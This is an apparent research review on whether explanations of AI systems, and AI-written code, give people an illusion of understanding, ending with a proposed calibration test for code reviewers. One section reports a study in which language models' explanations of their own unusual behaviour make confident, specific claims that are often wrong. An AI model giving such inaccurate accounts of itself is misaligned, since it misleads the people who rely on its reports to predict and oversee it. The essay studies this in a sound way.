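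The last drop in the online group's ratings, 0.99 points, is much larger than the drop Meyers and colleagues found among people who only copied out text. But the online participants had just read how many of the eight answers they had predicted correctly, which gave them good evidence and a strong hint about how to rate themselves.

It is less clear how inaccurate the first ratings were. Someone who rates herself a 4 claims to know which facts matter most, which may not be enough to choose between "41 to 60 percent" and "61 to 80 percent". On average, people's answers were only about one range away from the correct one.

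The study also can't show how much the explanations helped. Nobody took the test after seeing only the predictions, so the online group might have got 2.66 answers right without explanations. Their ratings rose by 0.42 points after they explored the explanations, but some of that increase could have come from spending more time with the loan requests.

### Data scientists and their plots

Most of Chromik's participants were new to AI. A year earlier, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) had found similar problems among data scientists, who build such models.

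Researchers watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanation tools on a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They had set up six problems for the data scientists to find. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions jump for people aged 38.

On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Only four noticed the problem with age. Another saw the jump and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Yet the group's average confidence in understanding the tools' plots was 5.6 out of 7.

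The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw plots with rearranged labels, which made the least important facts appear to be the most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but just as confident that the explanations were reasonable. They were also no more likely to voice suspicions about the model or the tools.

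Most people in the survey didn't know what the plots showed. Each plot had an axis for a score. On the plots that explained a single prediction, 5.6 percent of people could accurately describe what this score meant. On the other two kinds of plot, 1.9 percent could.

Still, people who were more confident that they understood the plots also answered more questions about them correctly (a correlation of .49). People with more machine learning experience tended to read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model. But reading a plot correctly is only a step towards predicting what the model will do.

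### Doctors, algorithms and a system that couldn't see colour

People may also prefer a human decision-maker because they think they understand how people decide. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people. Participants overrated their understanding of how doctors make medical decisions. As a result, they thought they understood doctors' decisions better than an algorithm's, which made them more reluctant to use the algorithm.

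Brief interventions made people feel they understood the algorithm better and made them more willing to use it. The interventions also worked in Google advertisements for an app that detects skin cancer, in a study with a sample of 14,013.

A patient who feels she understands the app may still be unable to predict which moles it will flag. That may not matter much to her if the app is more accurate than her doctor. But a clear explanation could presumably also make people more willing to use an app that often misses cancers.

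Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether explanations help people notice a system's fault. The systems answered questions about pictures and explained their answers. Participants always saw the picture in colour, but the system was sometimes given a greyscale copy. The researchers chose pictures for which the systems answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale.

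In one example, a system had to identify the season in a photograph. It answered summer for the colour version, but for the greyscale version it answered fall, "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The greyscale version contained no colour information, so the system had presumably guessed that trees are green.

Half of the 160 participants saw only the answers, and the rest also saw the explanations. All of them rated each system's abilities from 1 to 5 without knowing about the greyscale pictures.

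| Ability | Answers only | Answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing colours | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Recognizing shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| Recognizing materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
| Understanding the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 |

*Ratings when the system saw greyscale pictures, averaged from the published means for each system and set of pictures*

Explanations raised every rating, including the one for colours. Some of the increases may have been reasonable, because a system that can't see colour may still recognize shapes, and its explanation could show that. But the explanations should have lowered the colour rating, or at least left it unchanged. People could mistake a mention of green trees for evidence that the system had seen the colour.

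The explanations did help people distinguish between abilities. People rated the systems 0.57 points lower for colours than for shapes with explanations, and 0.43 points lower without them. This is a small gain, given how simple the fault was. However, the participants only judged what the systems could do, and might have done better or worse if asked to predict the next answer.

### Explanations from newer models

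The systems in these studies were much simpler than the language models people use now, which can produce a fluent explanation of almost any answer. Sarkar (2024) argues that these texts aren't explanations, because they don't accurately reflect the process that produced the answer, and suggests calling them "exoplanations". They might still help people predict a model's behaviour, just as someone can predict the tides from a table without knowing what causes them.

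*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether such explanations help with prediction, using two language models, one small and one large, that had behaved unusually or made mistakes. Another model, the simulator, read the conversation and predicted how the first model would respond to altered versions of the prompt. Sometimes the simulator also had the first model's explanation of its behaviour. The five simulators ranged from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to the much more capable Opus 4.8.

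The explanations didn't improve the simulators' predictions. The researchers also trained the two models to explain themselves better. The new explanations improved the weaker simulators' predictions but made the stronger simulators' predictions worse. These explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the models' behaviour, and the claims were often wrong.

This fits the older findings, but models rather than people made the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends this substitution on the grounds that the models' prediction scores correlate with how useful people judge explanations to be. This correlation is only partly reassuring, because the studies of loans and pictures suggest that people can misjudge what an explanation has taught them.

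*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises the further problem that a language model can make its predictions without using the explanation. If its predictions don't improve, the simulator might have ignored a helpful explanation. This can't fully explain the results of the experiment with five simulators, because the stronger ones did worse with the new explanations and so must have been using them.

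The older pattern therefore seems to hold for current models' explanations of their own odd behaviour, but the evidence for people is still indirect. The pattern may also depend on the task. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* cites work from 2025 in which explanations helped more with predicting a model's behaviour on tasks that need a skill than on tasks that need knowledge. For example, if a model explains its method for one sum, the reader may be able to apply that method to the next, but knowing why it named a certain city as a country's capital is less useful for predicting its answer about another country.

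### Watching a video and working on a problem

Research on explainer videos, short films that many students use to learn physics, gives a clearer comparison between receiving an explanation and using it. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports an experiment in which 149 university students watched one of two videos about force, each just over two minutes long. One correctly explained that a force makes an object accelerate, while the other taught the common mistake that a moving object has force stored in it and stops when the force runs out.

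| | Correct video | Mistaken video |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having understood (1 is the strongest, 5 the weakest) | 1.71 | 1.66 |
| Score for correct ideas (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Score for mistaken ideas (0 to 1) | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The two groups were about equally convinced that they had understood, although one had learned something false. Students in that group would wrongly predict, for example, that a puck sliding on perfectly smooth ice will gradually stop. Nothing in the video gave them a reason to doubt this idea, and it fits what people see when they stop pedalling a bicycle.

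*Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, December 2025) reports two experiments on whether doing a task after watching a video makes students' beliefs about their understanding more realistic. In the first, 96 students only watched a video about energy, while another 88 also spent up to half an hour applying its ideas to new examples, such as a car driving up a hill.

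The task lowered students' belief that they had understood from 3.60 to 3.30, on a scale where 5 was the strongest belief. But it didn't improve their knowledge. They scored 0.49 out of 1 on a test, and the students who had only watched scored 0.50.

Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer think the lower belief was more realistic, because test scores were fairly low. They also point out that belief and knowledge were more closely related among students who did the task (a correlation of .36) than among those who only watched (.21), but in groups of this size the difference could easily be chance. The students who only watched gave just one rating, so some of the drop in the other group may have come from being asked twice.

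The second experiment partly deals with this problem by including a group that only had to recall and explain the video's content. Their belief fell by 0.17 points, compared with 0.36 for students who applied the ideas to new examples. Both groups rated themselves twice, so re-rating can't explain the difference.

About a month later, students who had done either task judged their own knowledge more accurately than those who had only watched. But only 48 of the original 101 students in the three groups remained, and those who had only watched had started with less knowledge, so it is hard to attribute the lasting difference to the tasks.

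Active work seems to make people somewhat less confident, but it may not teach them more or make their judgements accurate. Feedback may matter as much as effort. The students never learned whether their answers were right, and in the loan study, making eight predictions did not lower people's ratings until they saw how many they had got right.

### When explanations have improved prediction

Some explanations do improve people's ability to predict. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that Wang and Yin found people scored better on tests of understanding when they saw which facts most affected a model's decision, or what change would have altered it. Hase and Bansal found that most of the explanations they tried had no effect. The exception was LIME, a method that describes how a model behaves near a single case, and it helped only with data in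 tables. Each fact in a table, such as income or age, means something on its own, unlike the dots in a photograph.

Explaining the whole model also helps. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compared "transparent" explanations, which showed how the algorithm worked overall, with Shapley explanations and explanations of what would have changed a decision. People who saw the transparent explanations were much better at applying what they had learned to new cases. Those who saw Shapley explanations tended to overestimate how well they could do this.

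People thought transparent explanations were easier to understand than Shapley explanations, but scored higher on a test of understanding after seeing the Shapley ones. The 2022 survey describes a study in which showing people the inside of a model improved their tested understanding but didn't make them feel they understood it significantly better.

Kaur and colleagues found a similar advantage for models that are simple enough to show in full. Half of their survey participants used a generalized additive model, which uses a separate curve for each fact and adds up the results, so plots of the curves show the whole calculation. They read the plots more accurately than participants who saw Shapley plots of a more complicated model, and the two models predicted incomes about equally well. A large language model has too many interacting parts to plot this way.

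*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), another survey, reports that experts usually gain more from explanations than novices do, and that people new to AI are more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. It also found that interactive explanations sometimes improved understanding, but not always. Participants in Chromik's study could invent any borrower they liked and still did only slightly better than chance.

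Mueller and colleagues recommend showing people where a system fails as well as where it succeeds, and having them explain or criticize its decisions. They also warn that randomly chosen examples may not help at all. The lender would learn more from comparing two self-employed applicants, a rural one with a risk of 60 percent and one in town with a risk of 20 percent, than from seeing ten more rural applicants.

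## Engineers reviewing AI-written code

A reviewer usually has to check and approve new code before it goes into a product. The code's author used to be a colleague who could explain it, but is now often an AI system.

By April 2026, AI was generating 75 percent of Google's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's AI model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase. The share is roughly 90 percent for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Most companies probably use less AI than these two. The 1,149 technology professionals surveyed by the software firm Sonar estimated that AI had generated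 or significantly helped with 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that engineers at Anthropic now direct the work, set its intent and give final approval. According to the company's training page *ai in the pr review loop*, once AI reviewers have looked for faults, people decide whether a change does what the plan intended and whether its risk is acceptable.

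If an AI system rewrites how an online shop calculates discounts, the reviewer can compare the new code with the plan. But to judge the risk, she also has to predict how the change will affect other features, such as refunds, which rely on the same calculation. Predicting the effects of an intervention like this requires a mechanistic understanding of the shop's software.

An engineer reviewing AI-written code may overrate her ability to explain how it works, as people do with zippers. Or she may know that she understands this code less well than code she wrote herself, and take more care. Both can be true, because she could know that her understanding is weaker and still overrate it.

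### Can programmers tell when they are wrong?

To spare reviewers from reading all the code, the AI can also write assertions, which are statements that should hold when the code runs. For a function that sorts numbers, one assertion might be that each number in the result is at least as large as the one before. The reviewer can then check the assertion instead of the function, but this helps only if she can tell a correct assertion from a wrong one.

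Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. The programmers saw short functions one at a time, each with a description and an assertion that a language model had written. They said whether the assertion correctly described what the function does and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. About half of the assertions were wrong.

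The programmers recognised 73.9 percent of the correct assertions but only 49.0 percent of the wrong ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 for both kinds of assertion, and also about 4 whether their answer was right or wrong.

One of the functions returns the numbers that two lists have in common, each only once. The incorrect assertion for it didn't account for repeats. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong. Of those who saw the correct assertion, 92 percent accepted it.

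The programmers rejected 49 percent of the incorrect assertions and only about a quarter of the correct ones, whereas someone tossing a coin would have rejected half of each. They could therefore tell the two kinds apart to some extent, but they leaned towards accepting. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people are inclined to accept what an AI proposes, or that finding a fault is harder than confirming that there isn't one. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling some of the programmers that a colleague had written the assertions.

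It is hard to tell whether the programmers were overconfident, as the title says, because a confidence rating of 4 out of 5 can't be compared directly with a percentage. The answer also depends on how many wrong assertions the researchers included. With equal numbers of correct and wrong assertions, the programmers were right about 61 percent of the time. If only one assertion in ten had been wrong, they would have been right 0.9 × 73.9 + 0.1 × 49.0 = 71 percent of the time, and a rating of 4 would have looked more reasonable.

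The more worrying result, which doesn't depend on the mix, is that the programmers felt no surer when they were right than when they were wrong, so they couldn't use their confidence to decide which assertions to check again. Time might have been a better guide, since they spent an average of 123 seconds on the wrong assertions they caught and 97 seconds on the wrong ones they accepted.

Most of the assertions came with a plain-English explanation, also written by a language model. Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that explanations would help, but found no overall benefit, even when the explanation matched the assertion exactly. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions seemed to do harm. Programmers who read these were right 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.7 percent for those who read no explanation, yet they were more confident (4.25 compared with 3.99).

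The evidence that confidence rose is stronger than the evidence that accuracy fell. Accuracy was significantly lower only in comparison with exact explanations (p = .037), and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. Still, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* also found that people did badly on what an explanation left unsaid.

Ten more programmers then did a few of the tasks while thinking aloud, and got 11 of their 50 judgements wrong. In 12 of the 50 they relied at least partly on a feeling that the assertion was right or wrong, and 7 of those 12 were mistaken. One programmer said, "I can't think of how I'm not right." Being unable to think of a mistake is good evidence only if the programmer has looked hard for one, for example by trying unusual inputs.

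Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted who would judge the assertions accurately. In Lawson's bicycle study, by contrast, cycling experts made far fewer mistakes than other people. Perhaps few programmers have had much practice at this task, since most of those in the think-aloud study had little experience writing assertions.

The assertions and explanations came from GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations older than the models programmers use now. Kaufman and colleagues reply that they were studying people rather than models. But a better model would presumably make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones might be harder to spot. The task was also much smaller than a real review. The programmers had to work out what one short function returns, but didn't have to predict the effects of changing it.

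### Do people know that they understand generated code less well?

The programmers in that experiment judged assertions about unfamiliar functions. People who have just produced code with an AI's help have more information to judge from, because they know how much of the work they did themselves.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an AI coding agent that edited their files directly while they reviewed its changes. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students didn't know they would have to answer questions about their code afterwards.

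The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but averaged about 67 percent on twelve questions about their own code, compared with 84 percent for the chatbot group. The agent group may have scored lower partly because they had more code to remember. Their main files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 in the chatbot group. The number of requirements a student met made little difference to how well they answered.

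Reviewing the changes more carefully may have helped. The seven students who at some point accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78 percent, compared with 62 percent for the six who at some point let edits through by sending their next instruction. The first group had also done better on an earlier web programming test, so they might have understood more anyway. They still scored below the average of the students who had written the code themselves.

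The agent group recognised that they understood their code less well, and rated their own understanding lower than the chatbot group rated theirs. They still preferred the agent. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared people's understanding of code they had written with their understanding of code they had generated. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional software developers. Each person wrote one short Java method (a block of code that does one job), produced another with the help of a chatbot, and only read the description of a third.

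The researchers then planted errors in all three methods, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked people to find them. The first two methods had four errors each, and the unseen one had five.

| | Wrote it themselves | Produced it with the chatbot | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
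| Share of found errors that people put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

People understood the generated code less well than their own, but better than code they had never seen. The difference between written and generated code in the time people took to find each error was just significant (p = .043). The last row shows that some of that difference comes from memory. Someone who remembers typing a plus will notice a minus without working out what the line does. Memory also helps a reviewer, but not with a change that nobody has made yet.

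Before the search for errors, 33 of the participants rated how well they understood each method they had produced, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 4.7 for code they had written themselves and 4.3 for code they had generated. Twelve people rated their own code higher, three rated the generated code higher, and 18 rated both the same.

In the interviews after the search, however, all the participants agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own, and nine said it feels more like unfamiliar code. Yet more than half hadn't reported this difference for the two methods in front of them.

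The participants may have been right both times. Each method was short, and three people said they saw little or no difference for tasks this small but would expect one in larger programs. Also, 24 of the 33 gave their own code the top rating, so they couldn't have rated it any higher. Or people may accept the general claim but not apply it to code they have just produced, just as someone may agree that most people overrate their understanding of zippers and still rate her own at 6.

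The interviews also took place after participants had searched for the errors, heard which ones they had missed, and been told what the study was about. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

People knew they understood the generated code less well, but that didn't seem to make them check it more. Ten admitted to checking it only superficially. "Tests pass, zap, done," said one of them. "That's a problem for my future self." Screen recordings showed no obvious difference between the two kinds of code in how often people ran them, tested them or reread the description.

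Producing a method took them an average of 14 and a half minutes with the chatbot and nearly 25 minutes without it. To protect their understanding, seven asked the AI for smaller pieces of code, and six spent longer studying what it gave them. Eleven were happy to hand over simple, unimportant or easily checked tasks, and were more willing to understand less in those cases.

AI help may not always lower understanding. Oertel and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library, and those who had AI help scored lower on a quiz about it. The other, by Alakmeh and colleagues, had 21 participants and found no major difference.

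### Why a correlation doesn't rule out overrating

In both experiments, people who rated their understanding higher did better. In Balepur and colleagues' study, ratings of understanding correlated with scores on the questions at about .58. Oertel and colleagues found that each extra point on their scale went with about 20 percent less time per error found. Both teams concluded that people's perceptions broadly matched their performance.

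That is true in one sense, but it doesn't show that people avoided overrating themselves. Suppose three reviewers each predict how many of ten questions about a program they will answer correctly.

| Reviewer | Prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 6 |
| Sam | 7 | 4 |
| Ines | 5 | 2 |

All three overrate themselves by three questions, yet their predictions correlate perfectly with their scores. A correlation compares how far each person's prediction is from the average prediction with how far their score is from the average score. Ruth is 2 above average on both, Sam is average on both, and Ines is 2 below average on both. The average prediction is 7 and the average score is 4, but this difference does not affect the correlation.

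The predictions are still useful. A manager who needs someone to review the shop's discount code should choose Ruth. But if he believes her own estimate, he will expect her to get one question in ten wrong, when she gets four in ten wrong. To find that out, he has to compare predictions with scores directly, which tests calibration and overconfidence rather than correlation.

Neither experiment collected ratings that allow this comparison. Balepur and colleagues converted their 1-to-5 ratings to the 0-to-1 scale used for the scores, but a rating of 4, which becomes 0.75, is still not a prediction of 75 percent.

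The correlation also combines the two groups. Suppose every student in the agent group had given a rating of 3 and every student in the chatbot group a 4. The ratings would still correlate with the scores, because the chatbot group scored higher. That would show only that students know they learn less when an agent does the work, not that any of them could tell how well they understood their own code compared with others in their group. Calculating the correlation within each group would separate these possibilities.

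The results for assertions and for people's own code contradict each other less than they seem to. A programmer may know that she understands her own code better than generated code, and that she understands code less well than a more skilled colleague, but still be unable to tell which of her judgements about a particular assertion are wrong. Kaufman and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each answer, and didn't find that they could tell which answers were wrong. The other two teams asked for one overall rating of each program or method.

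### Predicting what a change would do

Some of the questions in *(Im)Paired Programming* resemble those a reviewer has to answer when judging risk. For each of three pieces of their code, the students had to predict how a particular change would affect the web page's behavior. One question was what would happen if somebody renamed the element that shows whose turn it is, while the rest of the code kept using the old name. The right answer was that the display would never update.

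| Type of question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

*Average share of correct answers*

The agent group did worse on every type of question except those about the effects of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still understand how their page behaves even if they don't know the code. These questions can't have been very easy, since each group got a quarter of them wrong.

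The two groups may also have done about equally well because the questions showed the students the relevant piece of code. Anyone who knew how web pages work could reason out the answer without remembering her own page, and the groups had similar general knowledge. A reviewer looking at the discount code can reason the same way about the lines in front of her. The effect on refunds is harder to work out, because she first has to know that another part of the program depends on those lines.

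The equal scores are also imprecise. With three such questions per student and 27 students in each group, the true difference could be as large as 17 or 18 percentage points in either direction.

The students also had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, a reset button and coloured symbols, and both groups could use only the limited chatbot. The agent group did about as well as the chatbot group, even though they understood their code less well. According to Balepur and colleagues, the agent group's more complete code made it easier to extend, but their weaker understanding made it harder, and the two effects cancelled out. This is a plausible reading of the correlations, but the researchers didn't vary understanding independently of the code. Extending a page also differs from predicting what will happen to it, because a student extending it can try something, look at the result and correct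 it.

Testing people on a larger program might show who understands it and who doesn't. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to a sports-data web application, 3,818 lines of code written by other people. The students spent up to 30 minutes on one feature without AI, then up to 30 minutes on a similar one with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. After each feature, they answered questions about the application.

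| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests passed, out of 13 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Overall comprehension score | 52% | 48% |
| Questions about removing code | 57% | 50% |

The students' code passed many more tests with Copilot, but their understanding of the application didn't improve. Their comprehension score fell slightly, which could easily be due to chance (p = .59). Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they had already spent half an hour in the application before using Copilot. That should have raised their second score, so Copilot may have reduced their understanding without the comparison showing it. But tiredness near the end of a session of almost two hours would have lowered the second score.

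Two of the eight questions in each test asked what the application would do if someone removed a particular block of code. The students earned only about half the points on these questions in either condition. One student, whose code passed nine tests with Copilot, scored nothing on them.

The students whose test results improved most with Copilot also tended to decline most on these two questions (correlation of −.57). But the researchers looked at five types of question, and after they corrected for this, the correlation was far from significant (p = .297). With only 15 people and two questions per test, the result justifies a larger study but not a conclusion.

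Ten of the 15 students said Copilot hadn't helped them understand the application. One, who passed eight tests and scored 4.5 out of 15 for comprehension, admitted that they "didn't fully comprehend all the code" they were "putting in the files". These comments support the idea that people know when their understanding is weak, though the students didn't say how sure they were of individual answers.

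When Qiao and colleagues divided the students by comprehension score, the higher-scoring half had gone back an average of 10.8 times to look at the code after writing some of it, compared with 2.3 times for the others. Looking back may have taught them how the application works. But students who already read code easily might look back more often because they get more out of it.

### Professional reviewers and large systems

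The four experiments cover different parts of the reviewer's task:

| Experiment | Who took part | Code | Predicting the effect of a change | Ratings of confidence or understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals | One short function at a time | No | For every answer |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | A small web page, with about 125 lines in the agent group's main file | 3 of 12 questions | One for the whole page |
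| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and professionals | One method at a time | No | One for each method |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | 3,818 lines | 2 of 8 questions in each test | None for individual answers |

Only students had to predict the effects of a change, and those two experiments didn't ask how sure they were of each prediction. The one experiment that recorded confidence for every answer used functions of a few lines. In the two experiments with the larger programs, participants were writing code rather than deciding whether to approve someone else's.

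Research on professionals at work covers much larger systems, but it mostly records what reviewers do. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. The records don't show whether reviewers struggled to understand the code or understood it well and found more wrong with it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares people's review comments on AI-generated and human-written changes in public projects, and has the same limitation.

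*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) analysed what practitioners write about reviewing and found that they often complain of not knowing why AI-written code is the way it is. With a colleague's code, a reviewer can ask what the author intended and check the code against it. With AI-written code, as one programmer put it, "you're reconstructing intent". People who make this complaint know that their understanding is incomplete. But a reviewer who has reconstructed a plausible intent may stop noticing the gap, even if she has guessed wrong.

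Another survey, reported in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), asked researchers who program with AI how confident they were in evaluating its output. Their confidence was almost unrelated to how many methods they reported using to check the output (a correlation of .05 among about 460 answers). It was more closely related to how well they thought they could do the task alone (.30) and how well they thought the AI could do it (.33).

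The third view of the illusion would predict the last of these figures if people count some of the AI's ability as their own ability to judge its work. A more ordinary explanation is that people who have often checked an AI's code and found it correct have reason to trust both the AI and their own checks. A short list of checks isn't necessarily a bad sign either, since one good test can find more errors than several quick readings. The survey didn't measure whether anyone's evaluations were correct.

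The team behind Claude Code gives the clearest picture of professionals reviewing a large system that an AI mostly wrote. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes how the team combines automated tests and AI reviewers with human approval that depends on the risk of the change. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) write in the team's own account, *How the Claude Code team does code review*, that they aim for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reverts (changes that engineers have to undo).

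According to InfoQ, the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. This suggests that these engineers don't think they understand everything. But an engineer who agrees that nobody understands the whole system could still overrate her understanding of the change she is approving.

Counting incidents and reverts is a sensible way to check whether the whole process works, but it doesn't measure how well an engineer predicts what a change will do. If she thinks a change is harmless and an automated test stops it from breaking refunds, users are protected and nobody records her mistake. The count also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, such as a discount that is slightly too small.

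These studies give fairly good evidence that people who let AI write their code often remember and understand it less well, and that many of them know this. They also show that programmers can be just as confident in wrong judgements about short functions as in right ones. But none of them had professional reviewers predict what a change would do to a large AI-built system and rate their confidence, and then checked the predictions. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still called for controlled and field studies of how AI-written changes affect reviewers' calibration, especially among those with less experience.

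## How to test whether a reviewer can predict the effects of a change

An experimenter could test whether reviewers overrate their understanding by asking them to predict what specific changes will do to a running system and how sure they are of each prediction, then making the changes. Researchers have already asked programmers about altered code, and psychologists have standard ways of comparing confidence with accuracy, so designing the test would mostly mean combining these methods.

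### The procedure

Suppose the system is the online shop, and an AI wrote most of its code. The experimenters list small changes to the code and write questions about what each would do. For example, the shop currently rounds discounts to the nearest cent, and one change would make it always round down. The experimenters could ask whether a customer who buys a $9.99 item at 15 percent off would then get a different discount. She would, because 15 percent of $9.99 is $1.4985, so her discount would fall from $1.50 to $1.49.

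A second question about the same change is whether a customer who paid $8.49 for the item before the change would get exactly that amount back if she returned it afterwards. She would if the refund code looks up the old price, but she would get $8.50 if it calculates the discount again.

The reviewers study the code, answer yes or no to each question, and estimate the chance that each answer is right, from 50 percent (a guess) to 100 percent (certain). They also rate their understanding of the code from 1 to 7, so the experimenters can later compare the usual drop in these ratings with the reviewers' errors.

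The experimenters then randomly assign half of the reviewers to explain, step by step, how each change would affect the shop. The other half explain nothing. Afterward, everyone repeats the predictions and ratings. The experimenters need the second group for comparison because confidence can fall just from answering twice. Both groups should have the code open for the same length of time, or the explainers might improve just because they had longer to read.

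Nobody sees any results until everyone has submitted their second predictions. In the loan study, people working alone stayed confident until they saw their scores, so early feedback could easily hide the effect of explaining.

The experimenters make each change in a fresh copy of the shop, with invented customers and no connection to real payments. They can do this before the reviewers arrive, as long as the reviewers can't find out what happened.

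In a practice called chaos engineering, engineers at some companies write down what they expect a fault to do, cause the fault on purpose, and compare the result with the prediction. *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a review of the practice, gives the example of predicting that if one service fails, another will take over its traffic within 200 milliseconds without users noticing. Engineers start with small faults, limit how far the damage can spread, and keep a way to return the system to normal. According to *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018), a program at Netflix shuts down machines at random, and one prediction is that losing a single machine won't affect how many videos the company serves.

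These experiments test the system, but they would also test the engineers if each engineer privately wrote down a prediction and a probability beforehand.

### Scoring the predictions

The first score is overconfidence:

*overconfidence = mean confidence − share of predictions that were right*

A negative result means the reviewer was underconfident. The second is the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome:

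*Brier score = mean of (probability − outcome)²*

The outcome counts as 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower Brier scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

In an invented example, a reviewer is 85 percent sure of each of 20 predictions and gets 13 right. Her overconfidence is 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.20. Each right prediction adds (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.85² = 0.7225, so her Brier score is (13 × 0.0225 + 7 × 0.7225) / 20 = 0.2675. After explaining, she is 72 percent sure of each prediction and again gets 13 right.

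| | Mean confidence | Right | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before explaining | 85% | 13 of 20 | 0.20 | 0.2675 |
| After explaining | 72% | 13 of 20 | 0.07 | 0.2324 |
| Control group, second time | 81% | 13 of 20 | 0.16 | 0.2531 |

*Invented figures. The control group also started at 85 percent with 13 right, and each member gave the same probability every time.*

Her confidence fell by 13 points. Confidence in the matched control group, which explained nothing, fell by 4 points, so explaining accounts for the other 9. Explaining made her more realistic but did not improve her predictions. Before explaining, her Brier score was worse than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50 percent every time.

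If her confidence had instead fallen to 55 percent, the drop would have been more than twice as large, but she would have been underconfident by 0.10. An experimenter who looked only at the drop might have concluded that explaining had helped her even more.

The overconfidence score doesn't measure whether a reviewer knows which of her predictions are doubtful. Suppose another reviewer is 94 percent sure of ten predictions and gets nine right, and is 50 percent sure of the other ten and gets four right. Her mean confidence is also 72 percent and she gets 13 of 20 right, so her overconfidence score is also 0.07. But her Brier score is much better, at 0.1708, and she knows which ten predictions to check again. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions showed little sign of knowing which of their judgments were doubtful, since they misjudged incorrect assertions far more often than correct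 ones but were about equally confident about both.

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish bias, a person's general tendency to be confident, from sensitivity, how well she can tell her right answers from her wrong ones. They warn that a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy mixes the two. The Brier score also combines them, along with how often the person is right, so experimenters should report it alongside overconfidence.

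The Brier score, on which lower is better, also gives people a reason to report their actual confidence. Someone who thinks she has a 70 percent chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70 percent, 0.25 if she says 50 percent, and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of decisions about hazardous weather in aviation, used the score for this kind of judgement and compared the results with a control group's. In the invented example, the reviewer's score after explaining is about 8 percent lower than the control group's.

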